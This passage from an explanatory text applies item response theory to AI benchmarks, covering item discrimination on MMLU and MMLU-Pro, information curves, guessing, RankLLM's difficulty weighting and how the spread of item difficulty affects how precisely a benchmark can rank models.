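| Proportion correct | MMLU items | Average correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Average correlation |
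|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The MMLU-Pro columns leave out 22 items on which every model got the same score, because the correlation is undefined for them. More than a third of the items were easy for the newer models, with at least 80% of the pool answering correctly. The researchers take this as a sign of rapid saturation.

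On both benchmarks, the hardest items have by far the lowest correlations. On MMLU-Pro, the average is 0.06 for the hardest items and 0.50 for the easiest. Difficulty alone can't explain this gap, because the caps are the same for an item that 10% of the models solve as for one that 90% solve. Lucky guesses probably account for part of it, since they add noise mainly to items that few models can really solve. On MMLU's four-option questions, an item that fewer than 20% of the models answer correctly is below the 25% chance level, so the models must be drawn to a wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong.

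The mix of models tested can also give easy items higher discrimination indices than hard ones. If most of the models are strong and a few are very weak, an easy item that only the weak ones fail will correlate well with the rest score (the score on all other items). A hard item divides the strong models, whose rest scores are close together, so its correlation will be lower even if it divides them correctly.

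MMLU-Pro has higher average correlations than MMLU in all five rows. The difference is statistically significant in all but the 40% to 60% range and the top range, where MMLU has only two items. This fits the design of MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be a cleaner test and offers up to ten options per question, so guesses are less likely to be correct. But different models took the two tests. If the newer pool, which took MMLU-Pro, has a wider range of ability, its correlations would be higher on any set of items. The researchers acknowledge this confound. Comparing items with a similar proportion correct doesn't remove it, because two pools can have the same success rate but very different spreads of ability. A fair comparison would require the same models to answer both sets of items.

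The researchers checked whether the MMLU-Pro results depended on which models were tested. They enlarged the pool to 122 models and repeatedly drew random samples of 72 from it. On average, the new discrimination values correlated at 0.97 with the original ones. Leaving out all the models from any one of the five largest developers also made little difference. The ranking of items by discrimination is therefore stable when one broad mix of models replaces another. These checks don't show that it would stay the same in a pool of only frontier models, which is the pool that matters for ranking frontier models.

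Discrimination is also limited when a benchmark is very easy. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on more than 2,200 school science questions, grouped by topic and question type. The average proportion correct in these groups ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, and the average discrimination from 0.24 down to 0. In one group, high school recall questions about engineering design, every item met the paper's definition of trivial, which is that at least 95% of the answers were correct.

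Schroeder and colleagues ask whether their questions are too easy or whether the models have become good at school science. Item statistics can't distinguish these explanations, because both would produce the same matrix of right and wrong answers. The questions are too easy to rank the leading models, three of which scored 97% or 98% on a first attempt at both school levels. They still separate those three from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 80% on the middle school questions and 78% on the high school ones. A school choosing a small model to run on its own computers may need that comparison.

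### Low discrimination in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA

Zhou and colleagues found that discriminability tends to be lowest for very easy and very hard items. The averages for their 11 benchmarks differ considerably. Higher difficulty values mean harder items.

| Benchmark | Subject | Average difficulty | Average discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | −0.24 | 1.58 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.79 | 1.53 |
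| Chinese SimpleQA | Factual knowledge | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| HumanEval | Programming | −0.64 | 1.45 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | −0.60 | 1.38 |
| MBPP | Programming | −0.35 | 1.36 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense completion | −1.04 | 1.29 |
| ARC-C | School science | −1.16 | 1.28 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | −0.84 | 1.20 |
| TheoremQA | University-level theorems | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.19 | 0.86 |

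Zhou and colleagues attribute the low discriminability of GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA partly to their high share of very difficult items. Difficulty alone can't explain this, since Chinese SimpleQA is harder on average than GPQA Diamond and has the third-highest discriminability. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so models can guess correctly, while Chinese SimpleQA requires written answers. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that some questions in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA are too vague for even a strong model to answer reliably.

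The pool probably explains much of the pattern too. Zhou and colleagues added the four weak models because strong models alone would have solved most of the items and hidden the differences between benchmarks. This gave the pool two distinct tiers. An item gets a high slope most easily if all the strong models solve it and all the weak ones fail. One of their examples of high discriminability is a simple currency conversion based on the price of a gelato. Such an item can't help rank frontier models, even if it identifies weak ones well.

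In theory, an item's slope, like its difficulty, doesn't depend on the pool of models tested, but estimating it well requires models with ability near the item's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each item from only twelve right-or-wrong answers, so the results must depend heavily on what their neural network learned from other items. When they re-estimated the parameters from random subsets of the items, the new discriminability values correlated with the originals at between 0.74 and 0.82. They didn't repeat this test with different subsets of models.

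In their own data, the same 11 benchmarks rank very differently by information than by average discriminability. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA come first and second by information, and MATH and GSM8K come last. Low average discriminability is therefore a poor reason to drop GPQA Diamond from a comparison of strong models.

### Measuring discrimination from the choice of answer

The methods so far use only whether an answer was right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEval*, also use which wrong option a model chose. In their statistical model, every option has a certain pull, and an AI model picks the option with the strongest pull after some random noise. If the AI model knows the item, the correct option gets an extra pull, d. This extra pull is the item's discrimination:

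chance of the right answer = e^(c + d) ÷ ( e^(c + d) + sum of e^w over the wrong options )

Here c is the correct option's basic pull and w is the pull of each wrong option. For an AI model that doesn't know the item, d drops out of the formula, so with ten equally attractive options the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly. A model that knows the item has a 45% chance if d is 2 and an 86% chance if d is 4. A separate part of the method estimates how likely each AI model is to know each item, based on the model's abilities.

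In principle, the cap doesn't apply to this measure, because d describes the difference between knowing and not knowing an item, however few models know it. A hard item that only three models know could have a high d, but the estimate would rest on those three models' answers, so the shortage of evidence remains. We also can't tell from a high d which models the item separates, and a set of items chosen for d alone could leave the same ties among the top models.

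Wang and colleagues applied the method to 213 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and five benchmarks. They sorted each benchmark's items into five bins by discrimination and ranked the models separately on each bin. On average, the ranking from the top bin correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark, while the ranking from the bottom bin could correlate negatively with it. This confirms that d measures a real property of the items. It is weaker evidence that choosing items by d improves a ranking, because the full benchmark includes the top bin, and a random fifth of a large benchmark would also reproduce most of its ranking.

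They also weighted each item by its discrimination and ranked the models again. Two of the top ten models on MuSR moved by five places, while the first six on ARC-Challenge kept their positions. The weighted score emphasises the items that best separate the models in the calibration pool, so the weights would need recalculating for a pool with a different range of ability.

The method's main practical benefit is that models need to answer far fewer items. Wang and colleagues could predict models' scores on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark from answers to just 300 of its roughly 12,000 items, with an average error of 1.2%. That is accurate enough to place a new model roughly, but it could easily reverse the order of two models whose scores are less than a point apart.

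## Item response theory: where on the ability scale an item is informative

Item response theory gives a curve of an item's information across the ability scale. The curve can show that an item separates small models well but frontier models hardly at all, which a discrimination index can't do because it is a single number. The item's difficulty determines where the curve peaks, and the item's slope parameter determines how high and narrow the peak is.

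### The one-parameter and two-parameter models

The Rasch model, described earlier, is also known as the one-parameter model because its items differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a slope:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The formula is often written as P = logistic(a(θ − b)), where P is an AI model's chance of success on an item, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance whatever the slope. A model one unit above the difficulty has a 62% chance with a slope of 0.5, 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2.

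Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces the two-parameter model to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who used a curve based on the normal distribution in 1952. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, replaced it with the logistic curve, which is easier to work with. When the logistic curve's slope is multiplied by 1.7, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere. Some researchers still include this factor in their formulas, as Tan (2024) does in *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R*. A slope of 1 in their notation is a slope of 1.7 in the formula above, so slopes from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

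When two items have different slopes, the one that is harder for a weak model can be the easier one for a strong model. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, notes that this upsets some psychometricians. Suppose two items have a difficulty of 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. A model with an ability of −1 solves the steep item 12% of the time and the flat one 38%. A model with an ability of 1 solves them 88% and 62% of the time. The harder item in one pool of models could therefore be the easier one in another, even if the two-parameter model fits both pools perfectly.

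Birnbaum argued that slopes do differ between items, using data from 3,805 people who took five tests of English. Within each test, the correlations between items and the total score had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12, while chance alone would produce less than 0.02. *3PL IRT or Rasch?*, which sides with Rasch, objects that a slope describes how one sample behaved on one occasion and isn't a reproducible property of the item. Birnbaum's data can't test this objection, because they come from a single sample. For AI models, the MMLU-Pro check in the previous section is some evidence that discrimination is reproducible, at least within one broad pool.

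### Deriving an item's information

The statistician R. A. Fisher defined information as the reciprocal of the variance of an estimate (Baker and Kim, 2017, *The Information Function*). An ability estimate with a standard error of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, which corresponds to an information of 4.

An answer is informative about ability to the extent that the chance of success changes with ability. In the two-parameter model, P rises at a rate of aP(1 − P) per unit of ability. The answer is also noisy, and a right-or-wrong answer has a variance of P(1 − P). Information is the square of the rate of change divided by the variance:

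I = (aP(1 − P))² ÷ (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, where it equals 0.25. An item is therefore most informative about models whose ability equals its difficulty, and for those models its information is a² ÷ 4. Information adds up over items, so 100 items with a slope of 2 and a difficulty equal to a model's ability give total information of 100 and a standard error of 0.1 for the ability estimate.

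A very easy item provides little information about a strong model's ability, even though the model's answer is predictable. At 99% success, the variance of the answer and the rate at which the probability of success changes with ability are both about a twenty-fifth of their maximum values. Information is the square of that rate divided by the variance, so it is also about a twenty-fifth of its maximum.

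The slope has a less obvious effect. This table gives an item's information by how far its difficulty is above or below the model's ability.

| Distance | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

Doubling an item's slope quadruples its information at the peak. But when a model's ability is two units from the peak, an item with a slope of 2 is less informative than one with a slope of 1, and at four units the steeper item gives almost no information. At any given distance, the most informative slope is about 2.4 divided by that distance. This is why the gelato question from the previous section can have a very high slope and still not help to rank frontier models.

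### Separating two strong or two weak models

Consider two strong models with abilities of 2 and 2.5, and an item with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. The weaker model has a 50% chance of solving it and the stronger one has a 73% chance. Suppose a benchmark consists of n items exactly like this one. The expected gap between the two models' accuracies reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

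n = 1.96² × ( P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂) ) ÷ (P₂ − P₁)²

Here the variances are 0.25 and 0.197, and the gap is 0.231, so 33 items are enough. The formula adds the two variances because item response theory assumes that answers are independent once ability is fixed. Comparing the models item by item, which greatly reduced the number of questions needed in the first section, doesn't reduce it here because all the items are equally difficult.

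Now suppose every item has a difficulty of −2. The two models' chances of success are 99.97% and 99.99%, a difference of about 0.02 percentage points, and the benchmark needs about 39,000 items to tell them apart.

The result is reversed for two weak models with abilities of −2.5 and −2. Telling them apart takes 33 items with a difficulty of −2, or about 39,000 with a difficulty of 2.

| Difficulty of the items | Items needed for the strong pair | Items needed for the weak pair |
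|---|---|---|
| −2 | 39,000 | 33 |
| −1 | 5,300 | 112 |
| 0 | 730 | 730 |
| 1 | 112 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 33 | 39,000 |

Items that are too hard are just as inefficient. Telling the strong pair apart would take 279 items at a difficulty of 4 and about 2,000 at a difficulty of 5.

These numbers are lower limits, because when the expected gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap falls short of the threshold about half the time. To detect the difference four times out of five, a benchmark needs roughly twice as many items, which is about 66 if they are matched or 80,000 if they are badly matched.

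Under the two-parameter model, an item's difficulty determines how often two models disagree, while the slope and the gap in ability determine how often the better one wins when they do. The two strong models disagree on about 16 of the 33 matched items, and the better model wins about 12 of these. They disagree on about 18 of the 39,000 easy items, and the better model wins about 13. The better model wins 73% of the disagreements in both cases because the odds that it is the one that succeeds are e^(a × difference in ability), which doesn't depend on the item's difficulty.

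The figure of 39,000 items depends on the far end of a fitted curve, where a strong model's chance of failing is 1 in 3,000, so it is not a forecast for any real benchmark. Real models sometimes get easy items wrong, and some answer keys are wrong, so actual failures on such items may have little to do with ability. In that case, even 39,000 items might not be enough.

### The three-parameter model and guessing

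So far, a weak model's chance of success falls to zero as items get harder. On a multiple-choice test it falls only to about the chance level. The three-parameter model, which van der Linden credits to Birnbaum, includes this floor as a third property of the item, c:

P = c + (1 − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

One way to read the formula is that the AI model either knows the answer or guesses, and guesses correctly with chance c. A decade earlier, Sorum (1958), in *Optimum Item Difficulty for a Multiple Choice Test*, used an equation of the same form, with c equal to one divided by the number of options. Partchev gives the item's information as

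I = a² × (1 − P) ÷ P × ( (P − c) ÷ (1 − c) )²

With c at zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. With c at 25%, as on a four-option test, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and the item provides 60% of the information about that model that it would without guessing. The item is also most informative at an ability slightly above its difficulty. Tan gives the exact distance, which is 0.16 units for a slope of 2 and four options. The most informative multiple-choice item for a given model is therefore slightly easier than the most informative open-ended one.

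For the two strong models, the number of matched items rises from 33 to 51. With ten options, as on most of MMLU-Pro, it would rise to 39. Guessing is much more damaging when weak models face hard items.

| Difficulty of the items | Strong pair, no guessing | Strong pair, four options | Weak pair, no guessing | Weak pair, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 39,000 | 52,000 | 33 | 62 |
| 0 | 730 | 980 | 730 | 21,000 |
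| 2 | 33 | 51 | 39,000 | 57 million |

When models can guess among four options, the strong pair needs only about a third more of the easy items, because strong models rarely have to guess on them. The weak pair would need well over a thousand times as many of the hardest items. Without guessing, a weak model's rare success on a hard item is strong evidence of some ability, but with four options, nearly all its successes are lucky guesses, which make the few real ones hard to detect.

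The formula implies that, far below an item's difficulty, information shrinks in proportion to the chance that the model knows the answer if there is no guessing, and in proportion to the square of that chance if there is. For a slope of 2, each extra unit of distance below the item's difficulty divides the information by about 7 without guessing and by about 55 with it.

The three-parameter model is a simplification because it treats guessing as a property of the item, although, as Partchev points out, it is the test-taker who guesses. A test-taker, including an AI model, may also rule out some wrong options before guessing, so success can depend on how plausible the wrong options look.

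The floor is also hard to estimate. If nearly every model knows the answer to an easy item, the data contain hardly any guesses. Partchev warns that a typical program will then report a floor based mainly on its starting assumption, such as 20% for five options. Supporters of the Rasch model prefer to leave the floor out and, according to *3PL IRT or Rasch?*, look for lucky guesses with a statistic that flags unexpected successes by weak test-takers. This avoids correcting everyone for guesses that only some make. But on a hard four-option benchmark, lucky successes by small models are too common to treat as exceptions.

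### The most informative items in HellaSwag

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied these ideas to HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test from the first section. They estimated each item's difficulty and slope from the results of 102 language models on a public leaderboard. They then simulated a model in training, with 50 checkpoints whose ability rose in equal steps from −7 to +7, and calculated each item's information at every checkpoint.

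The most informative items changed almost completely over the simulated run, from very easy ones at the start to very hard ones at the end. Halfway through, at an ability of 0, the most informative items had difficulties close to 0. A higher slope made a large difference to how informative an item was if its difficulty was close to 0, but little difference if it was far from 0. The simulation was part of the argument for a method, described in a later section, that chooses different items for each model.

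Some shift of this kind follows from the formula for information. Hofmann and colleagues add evidence that HellaSwag's items span a wide range of difficulty, so the benchmark can have useful items for both a nearly random model and a strong one. The simulation is less trustworthy for the weakest and strongest models than for those in between. HellaSwag is a four-option test, but the two-parameter model doesn't account for guessing, so it probably overstates how informative the harder items are about the weakest checkpoints. No calibration model solved some of the items, and the calculation can't show which of these would be most informative about a model stronger than all 102.

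### Whether hard items should count for more

When every model answers the same items, item response theory doesn't support giving more credit for solving hard ones, even if those are the items that separate strong models.

Let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the probability of a model's whole set of answers is

θ × Σau − Σabu − Σ ln(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

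where each Σ is a sum over all the items. The model's ability and its answers appear together only in the first term. Birnbaum concluded that Σau, the sum of the slopes of the items a model solved, contains all the information about ability in its answers. The most likely ability is the one at which the expected value of this sum equals the observed value. Since the difficulties affect this calculation in the same way for every model that took the test, a higher sum always means a higher estimated ability.

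The two-parameter model weights answers by slope, not by difficulty. In one of Birnbaum's examples, two items have slopes of 100 and two have slopes of 1. The steep items determine the main order of the test-takers, and the flat ones only break ties. In the one-parameter model all the slopes are equal, so the ranking by ability is the same as the ranking by accuracy.

A two-item example shows why, when slopes are equal, the ability estimate depends on how many items a model solves and not on which ones. Suppose both items have a slope of 1, with difficulties of −1 and 1. One model solves only the easy item and another solves only the hard one. Solving the hard item is evidence of higher ability, but failing the easy one is evidence of lower ability, and the two offset each other. At every level of ability, solving only the easy item is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as solving only the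 hard one. Since this ratio is the same for weak and strong models, knowing which one of the two items a model solved doesn't help estimate its ability.

In the two-parameter model that Hofmann and colleagues use, correct answers to an easy item and a difficult one have the same effect on the ability estimate if the items have the same slope and every model answers the same test. Their statement that the effects differ is true when models answer different items, because 50% on a hard set then indicates more ability than 50% on an easy set.

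The ability scale stretches differences near the top, which can also make hard items seem to count for more. On 100 identical items with a slope of 1, going from 50 right answers to 51 raises the estimated ability by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. But the standard error also grows, from 0.2 at 50 right answers to 0.7 at 98, and ranking models by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by number of right answers.

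Because of guessing, the best weight for a right answer falls as the item gets harder, which is the opposite of what intuition suggests. In the three-parameter model, this weight is the slope times the chance of knowing the answer, divided by the chance of getting it right, so it is never more than the slope. For an AI model with an ability of 0, four-option items with a slope of 2 have the following weights:

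| Difficulty of the item | Chance of a right answer | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99% | 1.99 |
| 0 | 63% | 1.60 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.14 |

A right answer to the hardest item gets little weight because it was almost certainly a guess. Test developers studied such weights long before anyone used them for AI. *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test* (Lord, 1967) applied Birnbaum's three-parameter model to the American college entrance test and examined the best scoring weights for its items.

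### RankLLM's extra credit for hard questions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RankLLM*, take the opposite view and give hard questions more weight by design. Their method computes a competency score for each model and a difficulty score for each question, and each kind of score depends on the other:

competency of a model ∝ sum over the questions it solved of (difficulty of the question ÷ number of models that solved it)

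difficulty of a question ∝ sum over the models that failed it of (competency of the model ÷ number of questions that model failed)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The method repeats the two calculations until the scores converge, and adds a small constant at each step to make sure that they do.

The extra credit can be very large. Suppose 3 of 30 models solve one question and 27 solve another. If all the models had equal competency and equal numbers of failures, the hard question would have nine times the difficulty score, because 27 models failed it instead of 3. Each model that solved the hard question would also receive a third of its score, while each model that solved the easy one would receive a twenty-seventh of its score. Ignoring the small constant, solving the hard question would earn 81 times as much credit. Under the one-parameter model, a correct answer to either question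 would earn the same credit.

Zhang and colleagues ranked 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. Kendall's tau between their ranking and the ranking by accuracy was 0.85 in the main text and 0.88 in the appendix, so the two rankings disagree on roughly 30 of the 435 pairs of models. No model moved more than four places. The changes were smallest among the ten most accurate models, which moved one place on average, and largest among the ten least accurate, which moved 2.4.

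RankLLM places one weak model, Qwen2-0.5B, above another, DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, even though Qwen2-0.5B answered 20.2% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite answered 30.5%, or about 3,700 more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the hard questions, of which Qwen2-0.5B solved 5.5% and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite 2.4%. More than 60% of the questions came from multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing alone would produce success rates of 10% to 25%. The difference on hard questions could therefore reflect luck, or which wrong options each model tended to choose. The three-parameter model would give these answers almost no weight.

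Zhang and colleagues defend the method partly with a simulation of five models and 100 questions. Two of the simulated models each solve 85 questions, but one solves one more hard question and the other solves one more medium question. Zhang and colleagues define the first model as truly better, and they treat the tie produced by accuracy and the one-parameter model as a fault. This assumes the point in dispute, because a tie would be correct if the questions had equal slopes. In any case, a difference of one question would be far too small to rank two models.

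They also report that RankLLM's difficulty scores agreed with the majority of 20 human judges on 90% of 70 pairs of questions, compared with 63% for a simple count of how many models failed each question and 50% for the one-parameter model. This doesn't show that RankLLM ranks models better, because the comparison only covers the ranking of questions. The gap between the two baselines is also puzzling, since the one-parameter model should order the questions exactly as the count of failures does. The gap must come from the treatment of ties or from problems in fitting the model.

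Another argument for the competency ranking is that it is stable. When Zhang and colleagues removed 15 of the 30 models at random, the new ranking of the remaining models correlated at 0.99 with the original. A ranking by accuracy would do even better on this test, because removing one model doesn't change another's accuracy.

There can still be good reasons to give hard questions more weight. A company that needs a model for difficult research problems may not care how the model does on school arithmetic, but that is a judgement about what is valuable. Hard questions may also test an ability that easy ones don't, which is a reason to report separate scores. However, to show that RankLLM's weights measure general ability better than accuracy does, one would have to show that they better predict how models perform on new questions.

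### How information depends on the ability scale

Whether an item is most informative about models at its own difficulty depends on the choice of scale. Wallmark and Wiberg (2025) explain in *The Bit Scale* that one can stretch some parts of the ability scale and compress others without changing the order of the test-takers or their chances of answering any item correctly. This does change the slopes and the information curves. Doubling the length of one part of the scale doubles the size of any error there in the new units, which cuts the information there to a quarter.

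Birnbaum shows that the Rasch model, for example, can also be written with an ability of e^θ instead of θ. The chance of success is then ability divided by the sum of ability and difficulty. The table shows an item whose difficulty is 0 on the usual scale and 1 on the new one.

| Ability, usual scale | Ability, new scale | Chance of success | Information, usual scale | Information, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
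| −1 | 0.37 | 27% | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.03 |

On the new scale, the item is more informative the weaker the model is, rather than most informative at its difficulty. Neither scale is wrong, because right and wrong answers can't show which differences in ability are equally large. Once a researcher has fixed the scale, though, data can contradict a claim about the shape of an item's curve, as Birnbaum points out.

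After a change of scale, telling the two strong models apart still takes 33 matched items or 39,000 easy ones, because that calculation uses only the models' chances of success. The best item for a given model also stays the same, because the change divides every item's information at that model's ability by the same number. The change does affect comparisons between different parts of the scale, such as a claim that a test measures strong models more precisely than weak ones.

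Whether hard items discriminate more sharply than easy ones also depends on the choice of ability scale. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) found that harder items tended to have higher slopes in six sets of test data, and showed that a suitable change of scale could remove the relationship.

Wallmark and Wiberg propose a scale that depends on the test's items instead of the population that took it. Position on the scale is the total change, up or down, in uncertainty about the answers as ability rises. For a right-or-wrong item without guessing, the uncertainty goes from 0 to 1 bit (the uncertainty of a coin toss) and back to 0, so each item adds 2 bits to the length of the scale. A benchmark with 100 such items would have a scale from 0 to 200 bits. Adding 50 very hard items would lengthen it by 100 bits, mostly at the top, so distances between strong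 models would grow even though the models hadn't changed.

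## How the spread of difficulty decides what a whole benchmark can rank

The information curves of single items add up to a curve for the whole benchmark, and its shape depends on where the items' difficulties lie. A fixed number of items can measure a narrow range of ability precisely or a wide range more roughly. Ranking small and frontier models together requires the wide range.

### Three ways to place 100 items

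Test information at a given ability is the sum of the information that all the items provide there. The standard error of a model's estimated ability is one divided by its square root:

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

standard error = 1 ÷ √I(θ)

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times the information.

Suppose three benchmarks each have 100 items with a slope of 2 and no guessing. Every item in the narrow benchmark has a difficulty of 0. In the split benchmark, half the items have a difficulty of −2 and the other half 2. In the even benchmark, the difficulties run in equal steps from −3 to 3. This table gives the standard error for models of different ability.

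| Ability | Narrow | Split | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| −1 or 1 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| −2 or 2 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| −3 or 3 | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The narrow benchmark is the best of the three for average models and the worst for very strong or very weak ones. The split benchmark reverses this. Merging an old, easy benchmark with a new, very hard one could produce something similar, which ranks the weak models and the strong models well but those in between poorly. The even benchmark is not the best at any of the first three levels in the table, but its error hardly changes between −2 and 2.

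The differences are large enough to determine which models a benchmark can rank. The next table shows the expected score gap between pairs of models whose abilities differ by half a unit, measured in standard errors of that gap. As before, the threshold for significance is 1.96.

| Abilities of the two models | Narrow | Split | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 and 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 and 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

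A pair of weak models, at −2.5 and −2, would give the same results as the strong pair. The narrow benchmark easily separates the average models but is unlikely to separate the strong ones. The even benchmark comes close to the threshold for both pairs.

Rearranging the difficulties can't improve precision everywhere, because an item's difficulty doesn't change the area under its information curve. An item's information, a²P(1 − P), is the slope times the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability. Over the whole scale that chance rises from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve equals the slope. All three benchmarks have a total area of 200. Concentrating it in one place gives a tall, narrow curve, while spreading it over six units gives a height of about 33, which corresponds to the even benchmark's standard error of 0.17.

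A benchmark would need about 300 items instead of 100 to match the narrow benchmark's best standard error of 0.10 over most of the range from −3 to 3. Steeper items would also help, because each has more area under its information curve, but writing more items is easier than writing steeper ones.

### Why early test theorists preferred narrow tests

Psychologists worked out much of this while designing tests to select people. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Distributions of Item Difficulty* (Reynolds, 1965) summarises a 1936 study by Richardson of how a test's difficulty affects its validity for different selection decisions. Richardson suggested that a test for selecting a certain percentage of candidates should consist of equally difficult items, matched in difficulty to the ability of the people to be accepted.

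Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, gave this idea a mathematical basis. Lord wanted an index of how well a test discriminates at one level of ability, independent of who happens to take it, and defined it as

D = rate at which the expected score rises with ability ÷ standard deviation of scores at that ability

In the two-parameter model, D² equals test information when the items have equal slopes. Lord also reports that, for identical items, 1/D is the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability.

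The index needs both parts because a small error in the score doesn't imply a precise measurement of ability. In Lord's example, people with an ability of −5 average 0.3 right answers on a test, and those with an ability of −3 average 0.31. Their scores hardly vary, so the error looks tiny, yet the test can't tell the two groups apart. Likewise, the standard error of benchmark accuracy from the first section is smallest near 0% or 100%, where a score is least useful for measuring ability.

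Assuming that every item correlates equally well with ability, Lord then found that D at a chosen ability is highest when all the items are equally difficult and people at that ability have an even chance of solving each one. For choosing one scholarship winner from 100 candidates, for instance, Lord recommended items that the two best candidates would solve about half the time, rather than items that only one or two percent of all the candidates would solve.

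The two recommendations can lead to very different items. If all the candidates were about equally able, nearly half of them would solve each of Lord's items. If the best two were far ahead, perhaps nobody else would solve any. Similarly, someone choosing questions to rank the two best AI models would need to know how those two models do on each question, not what proportion of a large pool of models answers it correctly.

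Lord compared five 100-item tests that differed only in how widely their difficulties were spread. The test in which every item had a 50% success rate discriminated better than the others at every ability from −2.5 to 2.5 on Lord's scale, a range that includes about 99% of the people. Lord concluded that many ordinary tests would improve if their makers restricted the range of difficulty.

This seems to contradict the earlier tables, but Lord's items were much flatter. Their slope is about 0.85 in the notation used here, compared with 2 for the invented benchmarks. At a slope of 0.85, the results for 100 items are:

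| Ability | All items at 0 | Items spread evenly from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| −2 or 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Flat items provide information over such a wide range of ability that spreading out their difficulties adds almost no precision at the ends and reduces it in the middle. This effect depends on the slope relative to the spread of ability. If the test-takers' abilities were spread three times as widely, the flat items would behave as items with a slope of 2.55 do for the original group.

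Cronbach and Warrington reached a similar conclusion for multiple-choice tests in 1952. According to Reynolds, they calculated how well hypothetical tests would screen people and found that items should vary more in difficulty when they correlate more strongly with each other. They assumed that the items in most mental tests correlate weakly, so they recommended making all the items about equally difficult. They accepted that such a test would be less valid for people of very high or very low ability. For a test meant to reject the weakest candidates, they advised setting the average difficulty at or above the cutoff ability.

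In another article from the same year, *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests to the Distribution*, Lord calculated which tests are most reliable, meaning that two equivalent versions would give the most similar scores. Reliability was highest when the difficulties varied least and when the items were slightly easier than halfway between chance and a perfect score.

Test makers largely ignored this advice. According to Reynolds, theorists favoured equal difficulties, but practitioners kept using a wide range. Michigan State University's testing office recommended items that between 20% and 80% of students would solve. Reynolds tried to settle the disagreement with real answers from the university's final examinations in natural and social science, building three 50-item tests for each subject. One test had difficulties close together, one had them spread evenly, and one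 had clusters of items at the boundaries between grades.

The tests whose items were similar in difficulty tended to be the most reliable and agreed best with instructors' grades. The clustered tests did worst, although Reynolds had designed them specifically for grading. Each had only 50 items, so there were few for each grade boundary. But Reynolds also concluded that a wider spread of difficulty is better when items are highly correlated.

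The theorists' case for narrow tests therefore depends on having flat items or test-takers of similar ability. Students in a university class may be similar enough in ability, but a pool of models that runs from a small one on a laptop to the best frontier model probably isn't. The same theory implies that a wide spread of difficulty is better for ranking that pool, and that a narrow set of hard items is better for comparing only the top few models.

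### The attenuation paradox

When all the items have the same difficulty, making them steeper can eventually make the test worse at ranking people, even though each item then provides more information at its peak.

In the extreme case, an item's slope is so high that everyone above its difficulty solves it and everyone below fails it. A test with 100 such items of equal difficulty gives every test-taker either 0 or 100. It is perfectly reliable, because an equivalent test would give the same scores, but it only sorts people into two groups, which a single item would do just as well. If half the people fall in each group, about half of all pairs are tied.

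The decline starts well before that point. This table applies Lord's formulas to 100 items that half of a normally distributed group solves.

| Slope | Reliability | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1.7 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Reliability keeps rising, but the correlation with ability peaks and then falls. Lord credits Tucker and Brogden with showing this in the 1940s. The effect became known as the attenuation paradox after a 1954 article by Jane Loevinger. The name refers to the older theory of test scores, in which measurement error weakens, or attenuates, correlations, so a more reliable test should correlate better with whatever it measures.

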